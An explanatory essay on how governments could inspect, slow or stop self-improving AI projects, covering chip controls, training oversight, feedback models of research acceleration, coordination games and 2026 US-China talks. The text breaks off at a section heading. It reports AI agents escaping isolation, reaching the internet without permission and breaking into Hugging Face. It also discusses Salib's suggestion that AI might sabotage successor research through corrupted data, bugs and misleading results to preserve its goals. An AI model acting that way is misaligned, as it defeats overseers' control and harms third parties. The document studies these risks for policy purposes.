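# Government intervention in a self-improving AI project, before and after the model is released

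## What a self-improving AI project is and the stages at which a government could act

A self-improving AI project is an organised effort, usually inside a company, in which AI systems do a large share of the research that produces more capable AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, are trying to build self-improving AI while warning about it, Perrigo (2026) reported in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving AI*. At least one start-up, Recursive, says its whole purpose is self-improving superintelligence, according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026).

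A government that wants to inspect, slow or stop such a project can step in at several stages, from the purchase of computer chips to the circulation of the finished model. Its options depend mostly on who has the model. An AI model is a file, and while one company holds the only copy, officials need to deal with only that company. Once the company publishes the file, anyone with enough hardware can run it, and no single holder can recall it.

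### From Good's machine to the company research loop

The idea of self-improving AI goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

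This argument doesn't require a program to edit its own code. That idea comes from later theory, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Researchers now use "self-improvement" for several different things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists models that revise their own answers, models that train on data they generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research.

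AI companies mostly use "self-improvement" to mean that AI does the research that leads to the next model. Suppose a company has a finished model, A. Copies of A write code for the training system, run small experiments to find out which changes help, and produce training data. Staff decide which results to adopt. The company then trains a new model, B, which takes over A's research work. A itself does not change. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" both for this process and for a system that modifies its own files, and includes cases in which humans still do almost all of the work.

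*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the thing that improves as the whole research operation, which consists of the models and the procedures for testing, training and deploying their successors. On that view, a project can have a nearly closed loop and still employ many people, provided they check and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently. A law banning programs that modify themselves without human involvement would therefore probably miss the projects that legislators are worried about.

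An AI system that speeds up a piece of training code has improved a product, but not necessarily the research process that found the speed-up. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reserves the term for AI that improves the research process itself, and describes the effect of existing loops on frontier research as unclear.

Even so, AI already does much of the work. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In one experiment, Anthropic gave Claude-powered agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However,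 humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) reported that the company aims to have an automated researcher, which would set its own questions, by March 2028. OpenAI's staff still set priorities and decide what to develop or deploy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

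### What the file contains

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training, often hundreds of billions of them. The weights start as random numbers. A program gives the model a passage of text, compares its prediction with the words that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. The finished weights fit on ordinary storage drives, and running the model takes far less hardware than training it.

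Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, with far fewer examples and at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model to handle medical notes, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

### The five stages

**Obtaining chips.** At this stage the model does not exist yet. Chip makers, cloud companies and data-centre owners have the hardware, and officials can inspect sales records and building sites. They can forbid sales to particular buyers through export controls (rules that require a government licence before goods reach certain countries or persons), or refuse a site its power connection. They have less control over chips already delivered, which keep working unless the maker built in a way to disable them. The purchases are hard to hide because of their scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin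 and colleagues, 2026) estimates that investment in computing hardware has grown by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year over the past decade, and describes sites that draw gigawatts of power. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

**Training.** The developer now holds unfinished weights, in its own data centre or in one it rents. An official could ask how much computation the run will use, examine the safety plan and see test results from the partly trained model. A government could also require the developer to notify it or obtain a licence before starting any run above a compute threshold (a set number of arithmetic operations). Stopping a run is technically simple, although the developer keeps the last saved version. Detecting one is harder. Anthropic calls training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and points out that their inputs are general-purpose. A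 satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or serving video.

During **internal deployment**, the company uses a finished model before the public can. The self-improvement happens at this stage, so a law that applies only on sale or release takes effect after the model has helped to build its successor. An official could inspect the logs of what the AI agents did and the share of computing that goes to experiments they run. Ord lists possible restrictions: monitoring, retained human control, limits on how much capability may rise in a month, enforced pauses at set levels, and bans on certain approaches. The company can quickly cut a model off from its research systems, so an order to do so would also take effect quickly, but the official would need to know when to give it.

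That knowledge currently comes from the companies. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion of Anthropic's February 2026 account of the risks from automated research. In November METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). An inspector with legal powers could read the redacted evidence, but those powers do not yet exist.

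**Release.** A developer can release a model as a hosted model or an open-weight model. A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet and receive answers. The developer can see how people use the model, refuse a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model, and a government can order the developer to do any of these. Customers can fine-tune a hosted model only through the developer's service. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Officials can test the model before publication, and can delay or forbid publication. Afterwards they can order a website to remove the file, but this does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

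**The spread of copies.** By this stage, thousands of holders in many countries may have copies, and no list of them exists. A hosted model can also reach this stage if someone steals its weights. Officials can inspect the holders they find, forbid companies to host or use the model, and shut down individual services that run it. Over time, more people can afford to run a given model. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Some holders may also use their copies to start their own research projects.

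An active AI company is at several of these stages at once. It may be selling one model, using the next internally, and training the one after that, so a rule that covers only one stage leaves the rest of the project running.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard argument against waiting to see which stage causes trouble comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. He wrote in 1980 that while a society can still control a technology, it knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes the rest of his argument, that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious,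 change was expensive and difficult.

Self-improving AI seems to worsen both the knowledge problem and the control problem. Ord argues that larger jumps in capability between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by intermediate systems. Cars became hard to change over decades, as roads and industries grew up around them, but most of the control over an open-weight model is lost on the day the developer publishes the file.

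The dilemma is a tendency, though, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that history refutes its starkest version. Collingridge regarded nuclear power as a leading example, yet the United States has had only one large-scale commercial reactor failure, with no projected deaths from radiation. The article attributes this record partly to conditions that made control easier. The risk was concentrated in a small number of facilities, technically competent organisations ran them, and engineers could build in several layers of safety. The article expects control to be much harder when capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined. An AI project somewhat resembles the nuclear case while its weights stay inside a few data centres, but resembles the harder case once they are published.

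Genus and Stirling list keeping options open and improving controllability among Collingridge's remedies, and hosting a model for a period before publishing it would serve both. But Collingridge also thought that a society can change course more easily with many small units than with a few very large ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure. A handful of giant sites would be convenient to inspect, but on this argument a country could come to depend on them too heavily to shut them.

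### Regulating before harm and after it

Lawyers instead divide the problem by whether regulation acts before or after harm occurs. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) distinguished *ex ante* regulation (licences, inspections, research oversight) from *ex post* regulation (chiefly lawsuits for damages). Scherer thought AI would be hard to regulate either way.

The way people do AI research made it hard for governments to act beforehand. The work needed little visible infrastructure, and Scherer pictured contributors in a garage, a dorm room or the lobby of a train station. Participants could be scattered across countries with no contract between them. Developers could assemble a system from components that strangers had written years earlier for other purposes. The resulting system could be opaque, with defects that neither buyers nor distributors could detect.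 Nuclear plants and chemical works had not posed these problems, because regulators could see where they were and who ran them.

Acting after release is difficult because a system may do things its maker could not foresee. Scherer's example was C-Path, a program for analysing breast cancer, which found that the tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's prospects better than the cancer cells did, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. If a similarly unexpected result caused harm, a court would have to decide who should pay. It might treat what the system learned after leaving its maker as a new cause of the harm and so not hold the maker liable, leaving the victim without compensation. This defence is easier to imagine when strangers have fine-tuned the model.

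Scherer divided loss of control into a local kind, where the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, and a general kind, where no human can. A lawsuit does little about either while it is happening. Scherer concluded that if the possibility that an AI system might improve itself far beyond its creators' abilities proved more than theoretical, governments would have to act in advance. He proposed combining advance regulation with liability after harm. An agency would certify AI systems, makers of certified systems would face limited liability, and makers of uncertified ones would be liable for harm even without fault.

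Very large data centres have since weakened some of these objections. This is most true of discreetness, at least at the frontier. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Runs of that size need facilities that are hard to hide. Diffuseness matters less too, since a frontier run needs one organisation with a great deal of money. Scherer also worried that firms would move abroad because AI work had a small physical footprint. A company can still build its next site in another country, but it cannot quickly move an existing one. Scherer partly anticipated this change, writing that regulation would become easier if computing power turned out to be crucial.

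The other objections still hold. An inspector cannot tell from a data centre's size what the model inside it will do, and nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its weights the way an engineer reads a blueprint. One of Scherer's remedies for opacity was to make companies publish the code and specifications of AI systems they sell. Extending that rule to weights would end control over copies of the model and reveal only numbers that no one can fully interpret.

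The advantage a government gets from a project's need for large data centres is also temporary for any given level of ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed standard falls about threefold a year, so work that now requires a giant site will later fit in a smaller one. For published models the advantage disappears at once, because someone who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them doesn't need a giant site and could plausibly work from a garage or dorm room.

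## How fast self-improvement could run, and the case for and against acting early

How long a government has to act depends on which of two forces is stronger. A better model is a better researcher, so each improvement should bring the next one sooner. But each improvement also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are usually harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) weighs the two forces using an economic model of innovation in general. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so some of the concern comes from inside the companies trying to automate the research.

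### The feedback model

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, for example how much work a model gets out of a given amount of computing, and let E stand for the amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of what already exists.

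As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues write this as E = kA, with k a constant. Putting that into the first equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing by A gives a percentage growth rate of c × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as the software improves. Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, holds steady when r is exactly 1, and fades when r is below 1. (Ord uses the same letter for the exponent 1+λ−β.)

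The step from A to E is the weakest part. It works if all progress comes from making models run on less compute. If models become more capable instead, someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers one brilliant researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce still grows in proportion to A, and admit that this is questionable.

AI systems could do the work of millions of researchers. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a task that would take a human researcher one working day. That output is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. Even if this estimate is ten times too high, 2 million is still far more than the few thousand people a frontier company employs. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's.

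In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of the three include values at which progress fades.

Chan and colleagues use the central estimates to project a timetable that starts at full automation, which no company has reached. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Training efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months from software improvements alone. From there, the first doubling would take 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, about 17 months in all,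 progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The timetable depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, but Ord's account of the same economic model caps λ at 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the 17 months become about 23. With r at 1.2, the bottom of the range, the same calculation gives a little over three years, which is still short by the standards of legislation.

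If AI progress were ten times faster than it is today, a 30-day government review would span about 300 days of progress at today's rate. By the time officials approved a model, its developer could be using systems most of a year ahead of it by that measure. A law that took two years to pass would span 20 years of progress at today's rate.

### Four brakes, and how well anyone has measured them

The model already includes diminishing returns, as β. Researchers have measured them better than the other three brakes, though not well. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people publishing papers in each area, which is a rough proxy. Computing power also grew very quickly during the period they studied, so some of the progress they credit to software may be due to hardware, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training,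 which would make r too low. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also concluded that the feedback could outrun diminishing returns.

Limited computing power is the best reason to doubt the estimate of 1.2 to 1.9. Researchers find out whether an idea works by running experiments, and adding a million AI researchers does not add any chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got conflicting answers from two versions of their analysis. Chan and colleagues read the result to mean that a software-only explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but remains possible if small experiments are good enough. The published data cannot settle which is true.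 Ho and Whitfill, whose work is behind the estimate, found that allowing for limited computing power could cut the effective returns about threefold, to below 1.

However, software progress could still accelerate greatly despite a shortage of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a standard formula for two inputs that cannot fully replace each other. Under one setting of the formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers working on today's chips would speed up software progress by a factor of at most about 30, which is three times the pace in the 30-day example.

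Chan and colleagues group data with computing. After 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Models can generate their own training data where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, programming and much of AI research. In biology, progress may have to wait for physical experiments. AI research could therefore speed up a great deal while other sciences speed up less.

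Some tasks may also resist automation, which would limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research could go at most ten times faster. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks. But there is no good data on which tasks will stay difficult. For example, GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days, and it is hard to say whether that weakness will last months or years.

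The last brake is the time that some processes take, such as training runs, which can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much these runs would slow an accelerating project. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

When r is greater than 1, A in the equation above reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord points out that improvements come in rounds, and a finite number of rounds can only produce a finite result, so infinite growth would require the length of each round to shrink towards zero. If rounds have a practical minimum length, Ord expects progress to climb from its human-speed rate to a much faster but steady rate, and later to level off as the technology approaches its limits. This rules out the most extreme stories about an intelligence explosion but does little to rule out the tenfold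 pace.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI progress would probably not yet keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and chips.

The calculation has three links. More research effort produces better algorithms, at a rate of about one for one. Better algorithms produce more capable models, with a 1% gain in efficiency yielding about 6.5% more capability on a scale built from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. More capable models add to research effort, by an amount that nobody has measured directly. The product of the three has to exceed 1, so the unmeasured link has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each extra point on the index, which is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, has to raise research productivity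 by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues based a rough estimate on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI's effect on engineering was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9% per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true number further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the whole period, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

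*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives two reasons why officials should not rely on visible acceleration to tell them when to act. Progress can be fast without feeding on itself, for instance when a company buys more chips, and progress that has begun to feed on itself may at first look ordinary. Companies also learn from one another, so a group of them can cross the threshold into self-feeding progress together even though none would cross it alone. A regulator that examined each company separately could miss this.

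### Would AI systems refuse to improve themselves?

One more brake might come from the AI systems. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, takes the usual argument for fearing advanced AI and applies it to the AI. If people cannot be sure that a smarter system will share their goals, then an AI that builds a smarter successor cannot be sure either. (Salib uses words like "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system acts.)

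Suppose developers train a system to make paper clips, but it learns to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same scoring rule. The successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and learns to value casting instead. This is an improvement under the scoring rule, but the successor will use up metal that could have been bent, which is disastrous for the first system's goal, so the first system would have done better not to build it.

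Whether a system acts on this depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the risk, improving itself, and making a successor share its goals. Salib considers all six possible orders and argues that the abilities will most likely arrive in the order listed, from easiest to hardest. Most people can follow the argument about risk, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has worked out how to make a successor share its goals. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems have any influence over it.

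Events since then give little reason to rely on this. AI systems already do a large share of the research on their successors because companies tell them to. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist and game theorist Vincent Conitzer describes asking an AI system to train as large a language model as it could, and then to improve the result. The system did both, although the model was small. This is weak evidence, because the new model was far less capable than the system that trained it and hardly a rival. Salib could also reply that current systems are tools without settled goals of their own, which Salib's paper explicitly excludes from its argument. But that would make the argument nearly useless to a government, because a company needs only tools that improve AI on request.

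Salib suggests that AI systems might try to stop people from building their replacements by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code and producing misleading results. Any regulator would count that as a loss of control, even if it slowed self-improvement.

### The case for acting early

A developer collects the revenue from a faster research programme but bears only part of the risk. For example, in 2026 OpenAI gave hacking tests to roughly 1,200 internal agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. One counterargument is that companies already have a reason to be careful because courts make them pay for damage, and no regulator has to guess at the danger. Liability works for a break-in but much less well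 for harm larger than the company's entire assets, because a judgment it could not pay deters very little.

Competition also discourages caution, because a company that pauses to check its systems may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't. Even managers who share the worry therefore have a reason to carry on. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. A rule that applied to every competitor would remove the disadvantage of being careful, but no national rule applies to all of them.

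One argument for acting early is that there may not be enough time later. Chan and colleagues note that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to build, so a government that starts after the acceleration does will probably be too late. Defences can also take longer to deploy than threats. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to people one at a time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a century's progress compressed into a decade, and count highly destructive technologies and new ways of concentrating power among the challenges.

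Chan and colleagues give the main replies to their own argument. AI might become superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would leave more time. It could also speed up safety research and government work. That speedup would probably help most where attack and defence are both digital, and least with anything that requires manufacturing or clinical work.

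### The case against, and what its opponents answer

Forecasts of how fast self-improvement could run are poor. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a 20% chance, and forecasters with strong track records an 8% chance, that growth in effective computing (chips and software efficiency combined) would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. These forecasts concern different events, but there hardly seems to be a settled view. Politics adds more uncertainty, since local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A law based on a wrong forecast would impose burdens without any benefit. The best answer to this objection is that a government can prepare without restricting anything yet, by collecting information and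 writing rules that take effect only when certain evidence appears. This answers most of the objection to preparing, but it doesn't support a ban today.

Slowing AI research can also harm people. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and a patient who dies before a delayed cure arrives can't be compensated. But laboratory work is only one source of delay. Conitzer quotes Anthropic's remark that "more intelligence can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". If clinical trials are what limits how soon a new drug arrives, slowing AI research by six months would delay the drug by less than six months. Benefits that need no trials, such as better software, would be delayed by the full six months.

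Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government slow every company except the one it favours. The usual remedy is to base duties on measured capability instead of naming companies, and to let courts review the decisions. But there are so few companies at the frontier that even a neutral threshold may in practice apply to only one or two easily identified companies.

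A government that can inspect and pause the leading AI projects is well placed to take over what they have built, and it may abuse that power. Would-be autocrats have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and automating the functions of the state would reduce the number they need. Supporters of intervention reply that doing nothing leaves the same power with a few unelected executives. They also propose safeguards. Chan and colleagues suggest publishing the rules that government AI systems follow, requiring those systems to obey the law, and giving other branches of government their own AI tools. This reply seems the least satisfactory of all, because most of the safeguards depend on the government they are supposed to restrain.

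The remaining objection is that if the United States slows down and China does not, Americans will bear the burden of caution without becoming any safer. But a lead would not protect anyone from a system that its own developers cannot control, and Chan and colleagues note that a country about to fall decisively behind might threaten or attack first. The strength of this objection depends on how large the danger is and on whether a second project adds to it.

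### Two parties deciding whether to start

Conitzer analyses this choice as a game. Two parties, which may be companies or countries, each decide whether to start a self-improving project. Starting one gives a party a benefit of 1, but each project does expected damage d to both parties (Conitzer calls this r, which is unrelated to the returns to research effort). One party's payoffs are as follows.

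| What happens | Payoff if the risks add up | Payoff if a second project adds no risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2d | 1 − d |
| Only this party starts | 1 − d | 1 − d |
| Only the other party starts | −d | −d |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the risks add up. Starting then changes a party's payoff by 1 − d, whatever the other party does. When d is below 1, both will therefore start, and each ends up with 1 − 2d, which is a good result for both if d is below one half. Between one half and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because starting is the best choice for each party individually but leaves both worse off than if neither had started. When d is above 1, starting harms even the party that does it, so both will hold back without a treaty if they understand the danger correctly.

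The second column describes a world in which such projects either always end in catastrophe or never do, and nobody knows which. Once one party has started, the other faces the danger anyway and might as well collect the benefit. If d is above 1, each party wants to start only if the other does. The two stable outcomes are that both start or that neither does, and both parties prefer the second. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. Conitzer suspects that both parties could end up starting out of habit, because AI companies have pushed ahead with smaller projects for years without a catastrophe.

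In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by breaking its promise even if the other keeps its own, so an agreement needs penalties. In a Stag Hunt, each side wants to keep its promise as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so good information may be enough. Salib also suggests that AI development may be a Stag Hunt, and thinks Stag Hunts may be somewhat easier to resolve. Conitzer expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two columns.

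Nobody can say what d is. At an October 2026 event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting would be acceptable. Its suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the participants were imagining quite different outcomes.

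The table also leaves out bystanders. On the same assumptions, a bystander gets none of the benefit of 1 and suffers damage of up to 2d, and so loses even when d is low enough that both parties are better off for having started. As in the earlier argument about harm to outsiders, an agreement that suits two governments or two companies could still be bad for the rest of the world.

### The US-China talks of autumn 2026

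The United States and China had taken only the first steps towards an agreement by the end of November 2026. At the White House on 24 September, President Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides nevertheless set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that they also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk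 after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected competition to continue.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

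None of these reported commitments limits AI research done by AI, caps the size of a training run or lets either country inspect the other's laboratories. A rule about military decisions would not apply to a company that uses AI to build better AI. In Conitzer's terms, an incident channel could build some of the trust that a Stag Hunt requires, but nothing agreed so far would make either side keep its promises in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.

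## Controls on chips and training

The chip restrictions that Washington tightened in November 2026 are the most developed form of government control over AI. They began on 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration blocked the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, called the policy a landmark in US-China relations. The restrictions have always targeted a rival country rather than self-improving AI, and the American companies closest to automating their own research can buy as many chips as they can afford. But a government that wanted to slow such a project at its first stage would use much the same tools, and four years of experience have shown where those tools fail.

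### Why chips are easier to control than other inputs

Chips are easier for a government to control than the data, research ideas and skilled people that a frontier model also needs. Data and ideas cross borders by download or in conversation, and people can move. Chips can't be copied, and a large training run needs tens of thousands of them, which have to pass through customs and be housed in a building with a very large power connection.

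Very few firms can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over one of these firms can restrict supply without first finding every buyer. American export rules also cover many chips made abroad, because they are produced with American technology. These controls still depend on allies, and one proposal in the US Senate would compel countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

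Export controls are blunt because the chips are general-purpose. Officials can limit how much computing power a buyer has, but an export licence gives them little control over how the buyer uses it.

### Smuggling, renting and domestic production

A company barred from importing chips can get them through another importer. The most prominent suspected case involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in South-East Asia. Press reports put its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone on to China (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that were sent to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere.

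The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and later inspected the company on site (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a rupture with China. If that is right, the main difficulty was deciding to act, because investigators had already found the company.

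The total leakage may be large. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including server and cooling power, that is about a million chips. If they are scattered over many sites, they would be less useful for a single training run but still very useful for experiments.

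Some senators want the Commerce Department to track chips after sale. Under one proposed method, the chip would answer a coded message from a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia has left the region, although it wouldn't show who is using it.

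Renting chips was simpler than smuggling them, and until November 2026 it was mostly legal. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, concluded that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a data centre that someone else owned. Buying the same chips for its own foreign subsidiary has required a licence since November 2023, as the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) made clear.

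Chinese companies took advantage of this. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. The Information reported that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in the development of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to a summary in Cornelißen (2026), *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*. When Congress was considering a law on the subject, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called renting "a path of least resistance".

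China can also make its own chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, although American controls were supposed to hold Chinese production at about 14 nanometres (smaller numbers mean a more advanced process). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* presents this as one of several workarounds that American officials underestimated. They also underestimated what a developer could do with many weaker chips, which works but wastes power and engineering effort. And they relied too much on limiting how fast chips exchange data with one another, although a manufacturer could understate that speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could change later.

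Of the ways China can get chips, domestic production is the one export controls are least able to stop. The controls probably encourage it, because a Chinese company that can't count on Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei. Supporters can reply that China would have tried to build its own industry anyway and that the controls have made it start from further behind. Both arguments may be right. Chip controls therefore give a government worried about self-improving AI more time, but less of it as the other country's factories improve.

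The US government has also loosened its controls. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China and began reviewing them case by case, subject to customer checks and a 50% cap on volume. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also covers equivalent and weaker chips. The Institute for Security and Technology objected that the change would give China more high-end chips for frontier models and make enforcement harder.

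### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

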